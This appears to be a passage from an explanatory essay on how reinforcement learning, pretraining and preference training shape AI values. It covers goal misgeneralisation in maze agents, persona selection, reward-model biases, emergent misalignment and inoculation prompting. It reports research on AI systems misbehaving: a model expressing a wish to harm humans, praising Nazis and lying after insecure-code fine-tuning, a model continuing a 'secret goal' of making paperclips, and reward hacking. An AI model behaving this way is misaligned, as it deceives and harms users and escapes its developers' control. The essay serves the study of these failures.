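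The method also assigns credit crudely over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that REINFORCE in its full-return form reinforces every action in an episode in proportion to the same return. An agent that bumps into a wall twice on its way to the goal therefore becomes a little more likely to bump into walls. This mistake tends to correct itself if wasted steps reduce the return, because episodes without bumps are then reinforced more strongly. But that requires the agent to sometimes reach the goal without bumping into anything. If two things occur together in every rewarded episode, averaging over more episodes won't separate them.

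Practical algorithms usually compare an action's results with what the agent could expect. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected and lowers it for those that turn out worse. PPO also clips each change so one round of updates doesn't move the policy too far. With a limit of 20%, raising an action's probability from 0.5 to above 0.6 doesn't increase the objective any further until the agent collects new experience. Once an agent reaches its goal about as well as expected, training has little left to reinforce, whichever features of the goal the agent has learned to rely on.

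Developers use the same family of algorithms on language models. In the procedure that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the model writes answers to prompts, a second model scores them, and the algorithm uses the scores to take gradient steps.

### Features that always occur together

Suppose the goal in every training maze is a red cross. The agent's network has one detector that responds to crosses with strength 2 and another that responds to red with strength 1. Its tendency to head for an object is

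*z* = 2*w*_cross + 1*w*_red

when the object is a red cross. For a blue cross, only the first term remains, and for a red ring, only the second. Both weights start at 0, so the agent heads for the red cross with probability 0.5. It does so and gets a return of 0.6. With a step size of 0.1, the update adds 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.06 to *w*_cross and 0.03 to *w*_red.

The tendency to head for a blue cross is now 2 × 0.06 = 0.12, while the tendency to head for a red ring is 0.03. The tendency toward crosses has grown four times as much as the tendency toward red things, although the cross detector is only twice as strong, because the detector's strength counts once in the update and again when the agent next sees a cross. Further episodes with red crosses divide the credit in the same ratio. The 4:1 split comes entirely from the network's detectors, which is how inductive bias affects a single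 update.

Episodes that separate the two features can correct the split, but ordinary training improves the average return, which rare episodes barely affect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies an alternative based on regret, the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. In the corridor, the agent that always goes right has a regret of 2.6 whenever the coin is in cell 0, however rarely that happens. A training method that selects levels with high regret would therefore keep returning to that level.

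The study shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises expected return, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In its grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly sampled levels misgeneralised. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find a policy that minimised the worst regret. These methods can select only levels that their generator can produce, so someone still has to design the generator to vary the coin's position. The experiments nevertheless show that what an agent pursues can depend on how developers turn rewards into a training objective.

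### Training on one goal and then another

The red cross example involves one task, but developers often train a system on several in succession. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how an agent's whole training history affects its preferences. They used PPO to train agents in 8-by-8-cell mazes, with a new maze for each episode. Each maze contained one goal object, which was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring. The agent received a reward of +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Episodes ended when the agent reached the object or after 200 steps.

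They trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black goals. This produced 96 agents with two stages of training, or 108 agents including the original 12. They left out blue goals in the second stage because red and blue each occupy one channel of the image, so they are interchangeable for this purpose.

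To measure preferences, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They added one new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. For part of the analysis, they trained 190 more agents in mazes that sometimes held a distractor, a second object that gave no reward. This brought the total to 298 agents.

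An agent that has only seen one object at a time could behave erratically when it sees two. Brown and Young tested for this by giving every object a score, as in chess ratings, and predicting each choice from the difference between two scores. The scores fit only if the agent's choices are consistent with one another. For example, if an agent prefers A to B by odds of 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, it must prefer A to C by 9 to 1. They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicted the rest. Across all 298 agents, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

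The 108 agents trained without distractors had never faced a choice between two objects, so their rewards had not constrained these choices. For the others, training had covered at most one or two of the 276 pairs. Given this, 24 scores summarise an agent's choices surprisingly well. But the scores only summarise behaviour, and an agent would also choose consistently if it just headed for whichever object its network detected most easily. This still counts as a ranking under the operational definition of values, but it need not involve anything like a considered preference.

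### What the agents preferred

Brown and Young estimated how much each agent valued a feature by averaging the scores of all objects with that feature. Shape generally influenced preferences more than colour did. For example, the agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. There were exceptions, such as the agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the most influence of any feature, and black had the least.

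Brown and Young attribute the general pattern to the known tendency of convolutional networks, a type often used for images, to classify objects by shape. The low influence of black may have more to do with the mazes, whose walls were black. An agent that went towards anything black would spend a lot of time walking into walls. If so, an agent's surroundings, as well as its architecture, affect how readily it learns to value a feature.

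Values from the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue things and diamonds. On average across the two-stage agents, features that had appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did when Brown and Young replaced them with other features in that goal. Agents trained on a greater variety of features also tended to pursue more kinds of object.

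Existing values could also prevent new ones from forming. When Brown and Young trained the red-diamond agent further on a red cross, it valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The policy-gradient step plausibly explains this. The agent already tended to go towards red things, so it could do fairly well on the new task, and learning the new shape could improve its performance less. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

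The learning curves are consistent with this explanation. Performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. In some pipelines it didn't drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent had already learned to pursue.

### Training as repeated projection

Brown and Young built a mathematical model of these effects, which they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of an agent's network with ten hidden variables. The value of each feature depends on these variables, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. The agent chooses between objects according to the difference in their values. The model simulates training by changing the ten variables in the direction that makes the agent more likely to go to the current goal.

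Each feature has a salience, which determines how easily the agent learns to value it. In a simplified version of the model, where features don't affect each other directly, one stage of training changes the value of every feature *f* in the goal by

Δv_f = (c − v_goal) × s_f² / Σ s²

Here *s*_f is the salience of feature *f*, the sum runs over the goal's features, *v*_goal is the goal's value before this stage, and *c* is the value at which training stops. The saliences are squared for the same reason that crosses gained four times as much as red in the single update. Training stops at a finite value because the model includes a small bonus for unpredictable choices, which eventually outweighs the benefit of pursuing the goal more reliably.

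Geometrically, the hidden variables are the coordinates of a point. The points at which a red cross is worth exactly *c* form a flat surface, and training moves the agent to the nearest point on that surface, a step called projection. A second stage projects the agent from there onto the surface for the next goal, so its final position depends on where it started.

Suppose crosses and diamonds have a salience of 2, red has a salience of 1, and training stops when the goal is worth 5. These numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimated from the experiment. Every feature starts out worth 0. Training on a red cross adds 5, divided between cross and red in the ratio 4:1, so crosses end up worth 4 and red worth 1.

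The designers now train this agent on a red diamond. Because red is already worth 1, the goal needs only another 4. Diamonds gain 3.2 and red gains 0.8, bringing red to 1.8. Crosses stay at 4, because no cross appears in this stage and nothing in it penalises valuing them. Offered a blue cross and a blue diamond, the agent chooses the cross with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%, even though the last stage rewarded only diamonds.

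| Training | Cross | Diamond | Red | Chooses blue cross over blue diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 0 | 1 | 98% |
| Red diamond | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2% |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 69% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3.2 | 4 | 1.8 | 31% |

An agent trained only on the red diamond and an agent trained on the red cross first both end up valuing a red diamond at 5, so they would earn the same rewards in the last stage of training. Outside that stage, the first picks the blue cross 2% of the time and the second picks it 69% of the time. Reversing the two training stages reverses the preference, even though both orders use the same two rewards.

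The values that Brown and Young fitted to their agents differ considerably from those in the illustration. Training stops when the goal is worth about 1.43, when an agent reaches a lone goal about 81% of the time, and red is somewhat more salient than diamond. Features also affect each other. For example, training on diamonds raises the value of circles and lowers that of rings. With the fitted values, and assuming that training runs to convergence, the full equation predicts that an agent chooses the blue cross about 73% of the time after training on the red cross and then the red diamond, 19% after the red diamond alone, and 39% after the reverse order. The effects are smaller than in the illustration but go in the same direction.

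Projection also occurs outside this model. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analysed linear models with more parameters than their data can determine. Gradient descent on a new task stops at the zero-loss solution closest to the starting weights. If a task requires only that two weights add up to 10, a model that starts at (0, 0) finishes at (5, 5), and one that starts at (8, 0) finishes at (9, 1).

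This effect of history can fade if training keeps returning to the same tasks. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) also describes learning as projection. For linear regression on tasks drawn in random order, it proves an upper limit on forgetting (the average loss on tasks already learned) that shrinks in proportion to the number of tasks fitted. Order may therefore influence agents that meet each goal in a single stage, as in the mazes, more than agents that go back and forth between goals. These results are about linear models, and a deep network could behave differently.

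### How well the history predicts preferences

The maze results count against the idea that a system's last objective fixes its values, but they don't make those values unpredictable. Brown and Young's model predicts an agent's preferences from a description of its training, using 57 hyperparameters shared by all 298 agents. It identified the preferred object in about 88% of pairs, excluding near-ties, or 79% when Brown and Young ignored the episodes in which an agent reached neither object.

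They also measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, using a loss on which lower is better:

| Method of prediction | Loss |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.3679 |
| Last stage only | 0.2041 |
| No effects of one feature on another | 0.1765 |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.1534 |
| Full model | 0.1513 |
| Separate score for every object and agent | 0.0921 |

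The last row gives the lowest loss that any set of scores could achieve, but reaching it requires fitting 7,152 numbers to the same choices they describe. The full model closes nearly four fifths of the gap between uniform guessing and this lowest loss. Much of that improvement comes from knowing the last stage, and knowing the earlier stage as well improves the prediction substantially.

Order matters much less to the overall fit. When Brown and Young tested the models on held-out pipelines, the full model and the one that ignores order differed by less than the standard error of either. They acknowledge that order accounts for a relatively small part of the variation and that their model may not fully capture its effects. One reason may be that order can matter only in some of the pipelines. In the simplified equation, two goals with no common feature don't interact, and swapping the stages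 changes nothing when both have the same goal. Of the 96 two-stage pipelines without distractors, 48 have goals with no common feature and eight repeat the same goal, which leaves 40 where order can matter. Brown and Young found strong effects of order only when the goals had a feature in common.

Accounting for the order of the stages improved predictions more in a harder test, where models fitted only to agents with one stage of training were used to predict the preferences of agents with two. The full model had a loss of 0.1851, against 0.2018 for the version that ignores order and 0.2644 for the version that uses only the last stage. Predicting the results of a kind of pipeline left out of the fitting data is better evidence that the model describes how preferences develop than a close fit to the pipelines in that data.

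The sequence of goals predicts a great deal, which might encourage a defender of structural derivation, but it is enough only for someone who already knows the saliences. Brown and Young had to estimate these from the behaviour of trained agents. The reward rule does not specify whether a network will find crosses easier to learn than diamonds, so knowing the rewards and their order would be of limited use to a designer who had never observed a similar network in a similar maze.

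It is also unclear how far the saliences apply to other networks. Brown and Young trained all their agents with one convolutional architecture and one algorithm, in one kind of maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used PPO with a different convolutional network in their own mazes, and found that colour mostly determined what agents pursued. Their goal objects and backgrounds were different too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. But it suggests that shape outweighing colour is specific to Brown and Young's setup rather than a general feature of reinforcement learning.

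Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, which is a bigger problem for the individual cases than for the averages. They argue that the many similar pipelines partly substitute for repeated runs. That seems reasonable for a finding such as persistence, which they checked across many combinations of goals. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed alone can change an agent's preference, so the agent that kept preferring blue diamonds might not have done so on a second run. Brown and Young also point out that much longer training could weaken the effects of salience and of earlier goals.

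### Persistence in language models

There is some evidence that earlier values also persist in language models. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through two stages of post-training. They first went through supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, and then preference optimisation, where it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The study measured values by asking the models 550 questions on contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and having another language model classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

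Fine-tuning had a large, fast effect that depended on the examples. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, hardly became more neutral and instead gave more supportive answers. Both runs used the same loss formula, and neither data set was designed to teach a position on immigration.

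Preference optimisation with two popular data sets then changed these positions comparatively little. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which seems too strong for some of their figures. On climate change, one algorithm raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27, compared with the 0.38 from fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that preference optimisation had little effect because the better and worse answers in these data sets mostly expressed similar values and differed in style.

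To test this, they generated pairs of answers that took opposite sides and trained models to prefer one side. The results depended on the algorithm. PPO still left the model's position on immigration almost unchanged, probably because its objective contains a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model:

−E[r] + β D(π, π_ref)

Here *r* is the reward, π_ref is the model as it was after fine-tuning, D measures how far the new policy π has moved from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β allows larger changes. Earlier values therefore persist here because of the penalty, which was absent in the mazes. Because the penalty is measured from π_ref, two developers who use the same formula and the same reward are training towards different targets if they start from different models.

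The other two algorithms have different loss formulas and moved the model further on the same pairs. One of them, direct preference optimisation, strongly amplified the model's existing lean towards support. When the researchers swapped the labels to favour opposition, which the fine-tuned model rarely expressed, direct preference optimisation moved the model only part of the way towards opposition.

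## What language models bring from their training text

When post-training begins, a language model already has tendencies that it picked up by predicting text, most of which people wrote for other people to read. These tendencies matter because preference training with a penalty keeps the model close to where it started.

### Predicting the next token

Pretraining divides text into tokens, the words or fragments of words that the model predicts, and averages the cross-entropy loss over all of them:

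L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ_t ln p_θ(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

Here w_t is the token at position *t* and T is the number of tokens. The loss is calculated the same way whether a token belongs to a kind remark or a cruel one.

Suppose two collections of stories each contain many scenes in which a merchant meets a beggar and either gives him bread or kicks him. The merchants give bread 80% of the time in the first collection and 20% of the time in the second. If we treat each ending as a single token, the best possible model of the first collection gives the generous ending a probability of 0.8, and that of the second gives it 0.2. Both models have a loss of 0.50, so someone who knew the loss formula and the two losses couldn't tell which model had learned from which stories.

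The model of the generous collection would have a loss of 1.33 on the cruel one. The extra 0.83 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the frequencies P in the text and the model's probabilities π:

D_KL(P ‖ π) = Σ P(y) ln [ P(y) / π(y) ]

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe ordinary supervised training as minimising the model's divergence from the distribution of the training set. The loss function therefore gives training a target, but the text determines what that target is.

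Developers often do not want an assistant to imitate its training text in this way. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the people who produced the text had a wide variety of goals and skills, some of them not worth imitating. A model should be able to describe a misconception that half of all people believe, but it should not assert that misconception in half of its answers. The pretraining loss would favour asserting it that often if half of the relevant text did so.

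### From text to characters

A language model can achieve a lower loss by tracking what sort of person is writing than by using only average frequencies, although the loss formula has no term for people or their traits. Suppose half of the stories come from a writer whose merchants are generous 90% of the time, and half from a writer whose merchants are generous 10% of the time. A model that ignores the writer can do no better than give generosity a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. If the model can use the writer's identity, the loss falls to 0.33. Even if the stories are unsigned, one generous merchant raises the probability of the first writer to 0.9, and the probability that the next merchant in the same document is generous to 0.82. After a second generous merchant, the probability that the next one is generous rises to 0.89.

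*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses *persona* to mean the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has a single persona, because the persona and the situation together predict what they write.

Language models appear to learn a great deal about personas. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave the pretrained model, before post-training, the opening of a story in which Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David faces a dilemma and then writes a lukewarm reference. It is hard to see how a model could write this without representing, in some form, what David wants.

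### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. People who use a chatbot are mostly reading what the language model predicts the Assistant would write. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the idea predates their work.

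This account treats the selection as updating on evidence. Before post-training, the model in effect holds many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Training on an answer gives more weight to the hypotheses that predict that answer and less to the rest. The result is still a distribution over possible Assistants, so the context of a conversation can bring out a different one. The account also allows the model to learn in post-training that the Assistant has skills no character in the pretraining text has, such as knowing Anthropic's format for operating software tools.

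If this is right, training a model on an answer can teach it much more than that answer. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, claiming, for instance, that the United States had 38 states. In another, training a model to write insecure code led it to express a desire to harm humans. The loss in these experiments scored bird names and code, but someone who uses old bird names is more likely to write "38 states", and someone who plants security flaws is more likely to be malicious. Experiments that change only the framing of such training data test this explanation more directly.

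Some behaviour also resembles the training text more than anything that post-training plausibly rewarded. When researchers supplied the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips. This goal often appears in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of post-training encouraged it.

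Models' internal activity also provides good evidence that post-training reuses what pretraining built. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in this activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. Marks and colleagues report that the same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions corresponding to four character traits within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of the model OLMo-3. Those directions remained largely effective for steering the model's behaviour after post-training, which changed how the traits showed up without erasing them. These findings may exaggerate the amount of reuse because, as Marks and colleagues note, features left over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones.

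A more serious worry is that the account may be too flexible. In the comments on a forum copy of *the persona selection model*, one reader argues that the account would have fitted the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are well-meaning and badly trained, so the account could also have explained a model that stayed harmless. Someone points out in reply that the flaws in the training examples looked deliberate, since the user asked for something ordinary and the answer inserted a vulnerability for no apparent reason. That weakens the objection in this case, but the reader still seems right that successful predictions would be worth more than explanations made afterwards.

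Experiments that change the pretraining text, which doesn't require a different loss formula, come closer to such a test. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues, who increased the share of pretraining text describing AI systems that behave badly, and got an assistant that behaved worse after post-training. Increasing the share of text about well-behaved AI systems had the opposite effect.

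Other results fit the idea of selection less well. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training a model on third-person stories about humans can transfer the characters' traits to the Assistant, even though the stories contain no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like. Some of these traits were arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. Pretraining is unlikely to have supplied a coherent character with this habit for post-training to select. Here the text influences the Assistant by adding to its character.

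### Goals beyond the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's character accounts for everything an AI assistant pursues. Post-training might also give the language model goals of its own, beyond producing plausible text, so that it plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. At the other extreme, the language model might have no goals and run the Assistant much as an operating system runs a program. In an intermediate case, training that rewards keeping users engaged might teach a model a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character the user finds most engaging. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

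In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide whether to ask for a calculation about dice or a script for poisoning a city's water. The model gave an 88% probability to the outcome that led to the dice calculation and 1% to the other. Over many variants, the post-trained model favoured the outcomes that led to tasks it preferred, while the model before post-training typically gave both outcomes about 50%. So post-training had affected text that was not in the Assistant's voice. The experiment does not show whether the language model acquired preferences of its own or the Assistant's traits spread to everything it writes.

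They also doubt whether the account will hold under heavier post-training. Networks that start from random parameters can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, so any goals they have cannot come from characters in a text. With enough reinforcement learning, a language model might likewise develop goals that don't belong to any character it has read about. Marks and colleagues have the impression, but no measurement, that the account has not become less useful since 2025, when developers substantially scaled up post-training. In the forum discussion, one commenter expects reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant gradually until it no longer resembles any character in the text, rather than create a separate agent behind it. In that case, the system's values would depend more on the reward and less on the pretraining text than they do now.

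### What a reward does to a starting model

For preference training with a penalty, it is possible to work out exactly how the reward and the starting model combine. For a prompt *x*, training looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where *y* runs over possible answers. This is the penalised objective from the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, turned into something to maximise, with the KL divergence measuring the distance from the starting model π_ref and β again setting the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues also start from a fine-tuned model, so π_ref includes what fine-tuning taught as well as what pretraining did.

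*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Keep the prompt fixed and leave it out of the notation. The probabilities π(y) have to add up to 1, so add a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to the objective, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for maximising under a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

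r(y) − β( ln [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, this rearranges to ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + *c*, where *c* is a constant. Taking exponentials and restoring the prompt gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the only maximum, because the objective equals β ln Z(x) − β D_KL(π ‖ π*), and the divergence is zero only when π is π*. In other words, ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, and then rescales.

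Suppose answer A gets a reward of 1 and answer B gets 0. Training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 148 when β is 0.2. If the model initially gives A a 10% probability, the odds are 1 to 9, or 0.11. With β = 1, they rise to 0.30, a probability of 23%.

| Penalty strength | Model that starts at 10% for A | Model that starts at 50% for A |
|---|---|---|
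| β = 1 | 23% | 73% |
| β = 0.2 | 94% | 99% |

With the weaker optimisation, the starting model matters more than the reward. The reward raises the probability of A by 13 or 23 percentage points, depending on the starting model, whereas starting at 50% instead of 10% raises the final probability by 50 points. With the stronger optimisation, the choice of starting model makes a difference of only 5 points. The result depends causally on the reward in every case, but the reward does not settle it, since the same reward and the same β lead to 23% from one starting model and 73% from another. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the more general point that the target distribution of training depends jointly on the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty.

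Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The formula describes the probabilities of answers to each prompt separately, and does not determine how training on some prompts changes the answers to others. Persona selection is meant to explain that change, so although the formula resembles a mathematical version of persona selection, the two differ in scope.

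### When two answers earn the same reward

A defender of structural derivation might accept these figures and reply that developers only need to optimise harder. This works only if the reward distinguishes between the answers, in which case both models give A a probability approaching 100% as β approaches zero. A reward of 1 for any correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, for example, does not distinguish a warm correct answer from a curt one.

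| | Warm and correct | Curt and correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| β = 1 | 18.6% | 4.6% | 76.8% |
| β = 0.2 | 75.4% | 18.9% | 5.7% |
| β approaching 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Warm answers are four times as likely as curt ones in every row because training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. If another starting model gave 2% to warm answers and 8% to curt ones, it would end up mostly curt, with the same average reward. Optimising harder reduces the starting model's influence on whether the answer is correct, but leaves the ratio of warm to curt answers unchanged.

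In the table, warm answers rise from 8% to 75%, and anyone who saw only this increase might wrongly conclude that the developers had rewarded warmth. A reward for solving math problems could likewise make some manner or attitude much more common just because the starting model tended to combine it with correct solutions.

Nor can an observer recover the reward from the finished model alone. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula to give

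r(x, y) = β ln [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so differences in reward depend on how far each answer's probability has moved from its value under π_ref. Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, β = 1, and the trained model gives A a probability of 73%. The model could have started at 50% and earned 1 more for A than for B, or started at 10% and earned about 3.2 more. It could also have started at 73% and received equal rewards for both.

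### The reward model has a history too

Developers often get the reward from a second network, the reward model, rather than specifying it themselves. They train this network to predict which of two answers people prefer, and they usually build it from a pretrained language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied whether the choice of that language model affects the rewards.

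Researchers tested ten leading reward models based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama with questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and ranked the scores that the models gave to possible replies. Those based on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and those based on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The same difference appeared in the probabilities that smaller Gemma and Llama models assigned to these words before any post-training.

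Existing reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a small Gemma model and a small Llama model, using the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then levelled off without closing. Further experiments suggested that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. In an exploratory test with a third family, Qwen, the gaps remained even after 100,000.

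These results concern one-word replies, and the reward models in the controlled experiment were small. Gemma and Llama also differ in more than their pretraining text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the text from that of the architecture. The results still complicate inferring a system's values from its reward, because the two reward models ranked the same words differently despite having the same loss formula and learning from the same human judgements. A developer who uses one of them to train an assistant introduces a pretrained model's leanings twice, through π_ref and through *r*.

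### From the ideal optimum to a real training run

The formula describes the best possible policy under the penalised objective. A finite training run may not reach that policy, and the network may be unable to represent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the network can't represent it and β is small, training tends towards mode collapse, in which the model produces only a narrow range of the answers that earn the reward. Instead of keeping the 4:1 ratio of warm to curt answers, the model might then give nearly all of one kind. The starting model would have less influence on the exact proportions, but the reward still wouldn't determine which kind remained.

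The penalty may also matter less than the formula suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often changes little in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from where it began. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method that periodically replaces π_ref with a recent copy of the model being trained, so that the penalty doesn't stall progress. If each round reached its optimum, five rounds with β = 1 would multiply the odds of A by 148, as would one round with β = 0.2. Answers with equal rewards would keep their original ratio through all five rounds.

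Other methods in the survey drop the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy without a penalty puts all of its probability on the answers with the highest reward. If several answers tie, every way of dividing the probability among them is equally good, and the split that training produces depends on the starting model, the optimiser and chance.

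## Identical training answers that teach different values

The associations a model starts with also affect what it learns from a single training answer, so the words around that answer may matter. Researchers have tested this by changing the words around the training answers while keeping the answers and the loss formula the same. Their experiments are probably the closest thing to a controlled test of whether the behaviour designers train determines what a system values.

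### Insecure code for two kinds of request

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming conversations in which users asked for ordinary help and the assistant gave them insecure code without saying so. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as praising Nazis, lying about facts and offering dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

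The usual test for emergent misalignment is a set of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Researchers collect many answers to each question and have another model judge them. Dubiński and colleagues report that, after training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts evoked a coding context.

Betley's team also trained models on two control data sets. One kept the users' requests and replaced the answers with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers and changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what vulnerable code looks like.

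| Users' requests | Assistant's answers | Broad misalignment on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help with code | Insecure code | Yes |
| Ordinary help with code | Secure code | No |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | Insecure code | No |

In the first two rows, changing what the model learned to say also changed its behaviour elsewhere, which is evidence that this behaviour depends causally on the training. The first and third rows are evidence against inferring a model's values from its trained behaviour. A developer who looked only at the assistant's answers could not tell these two data sets apart, yet one produced a broadly misaligned model and the other apparently did not.

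Betley's team suggested that the requests matter because they change what the answers imply about the assistant. An assistant that writes flawed code for a teacher has an innocent reason to do so, while one that slips flaws into a stranger's program probably doesn't. The persona selection model would explain the result the same way. But the teaching requests differed from the ordinary ones in many ways and varied from example to example, so this comparison alone can't show that the meaning of the requests made the difference.

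### Asking for the unwanted trait

In October 2025, two groups published a more systematic version of the same manipulation, which they called inoculation prompting. Before fine-tuning, the researchers edit the training prompts to instruct the model to show the trait they don't want it to learn, without changing the answers. After training, they remove the instruction and check whether the model still shows the trait.

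Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, began with a simple case. They had a model rewrite worked solutions to short maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. Fine-tuning on these solutions normally teaches a model both habits. They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on these solutions, giving the copies different instructions, and tested them with a neutral prompt that asked them to be concise.

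| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| To be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
| To respond always in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| To speak always in capitals | 0% | 96% |

The last two models each learned a different trait from the same answers, and neither had seen a training answer in the style it ended up using. The result depends on the test prompt. When the researchers told the model in the second row only that it was a helpful assistant, it used English capitals 35% of the time. In a larger model, GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

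Choosing Spanish over English counts as a value under the operational definition because it ranks options, but emergent misalignment is closer to what most people mean by values. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three data sets that cause it: insecure code, low-stakes reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases. The models trained on insecure code with this instruction still wrote insecure code when tested without it, so they had learned the narrow behaviour from the training answers without most of the broader misalignment that usually accompanies it.

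These experiments also tested whether any change of prompt would prevent emergent misalignment. One instruction stated that the model wrote code for users and that this code often had subtle errors. A placebo with nearly the same wording replaced the mention of errors with a statement that users often asked for code. The first instruction worked and the placebo didn't. Word choice could also matter a great deal. Instructions containing "malicious" almost eliminated misaligned answers, while "You are evil" had much less effect.

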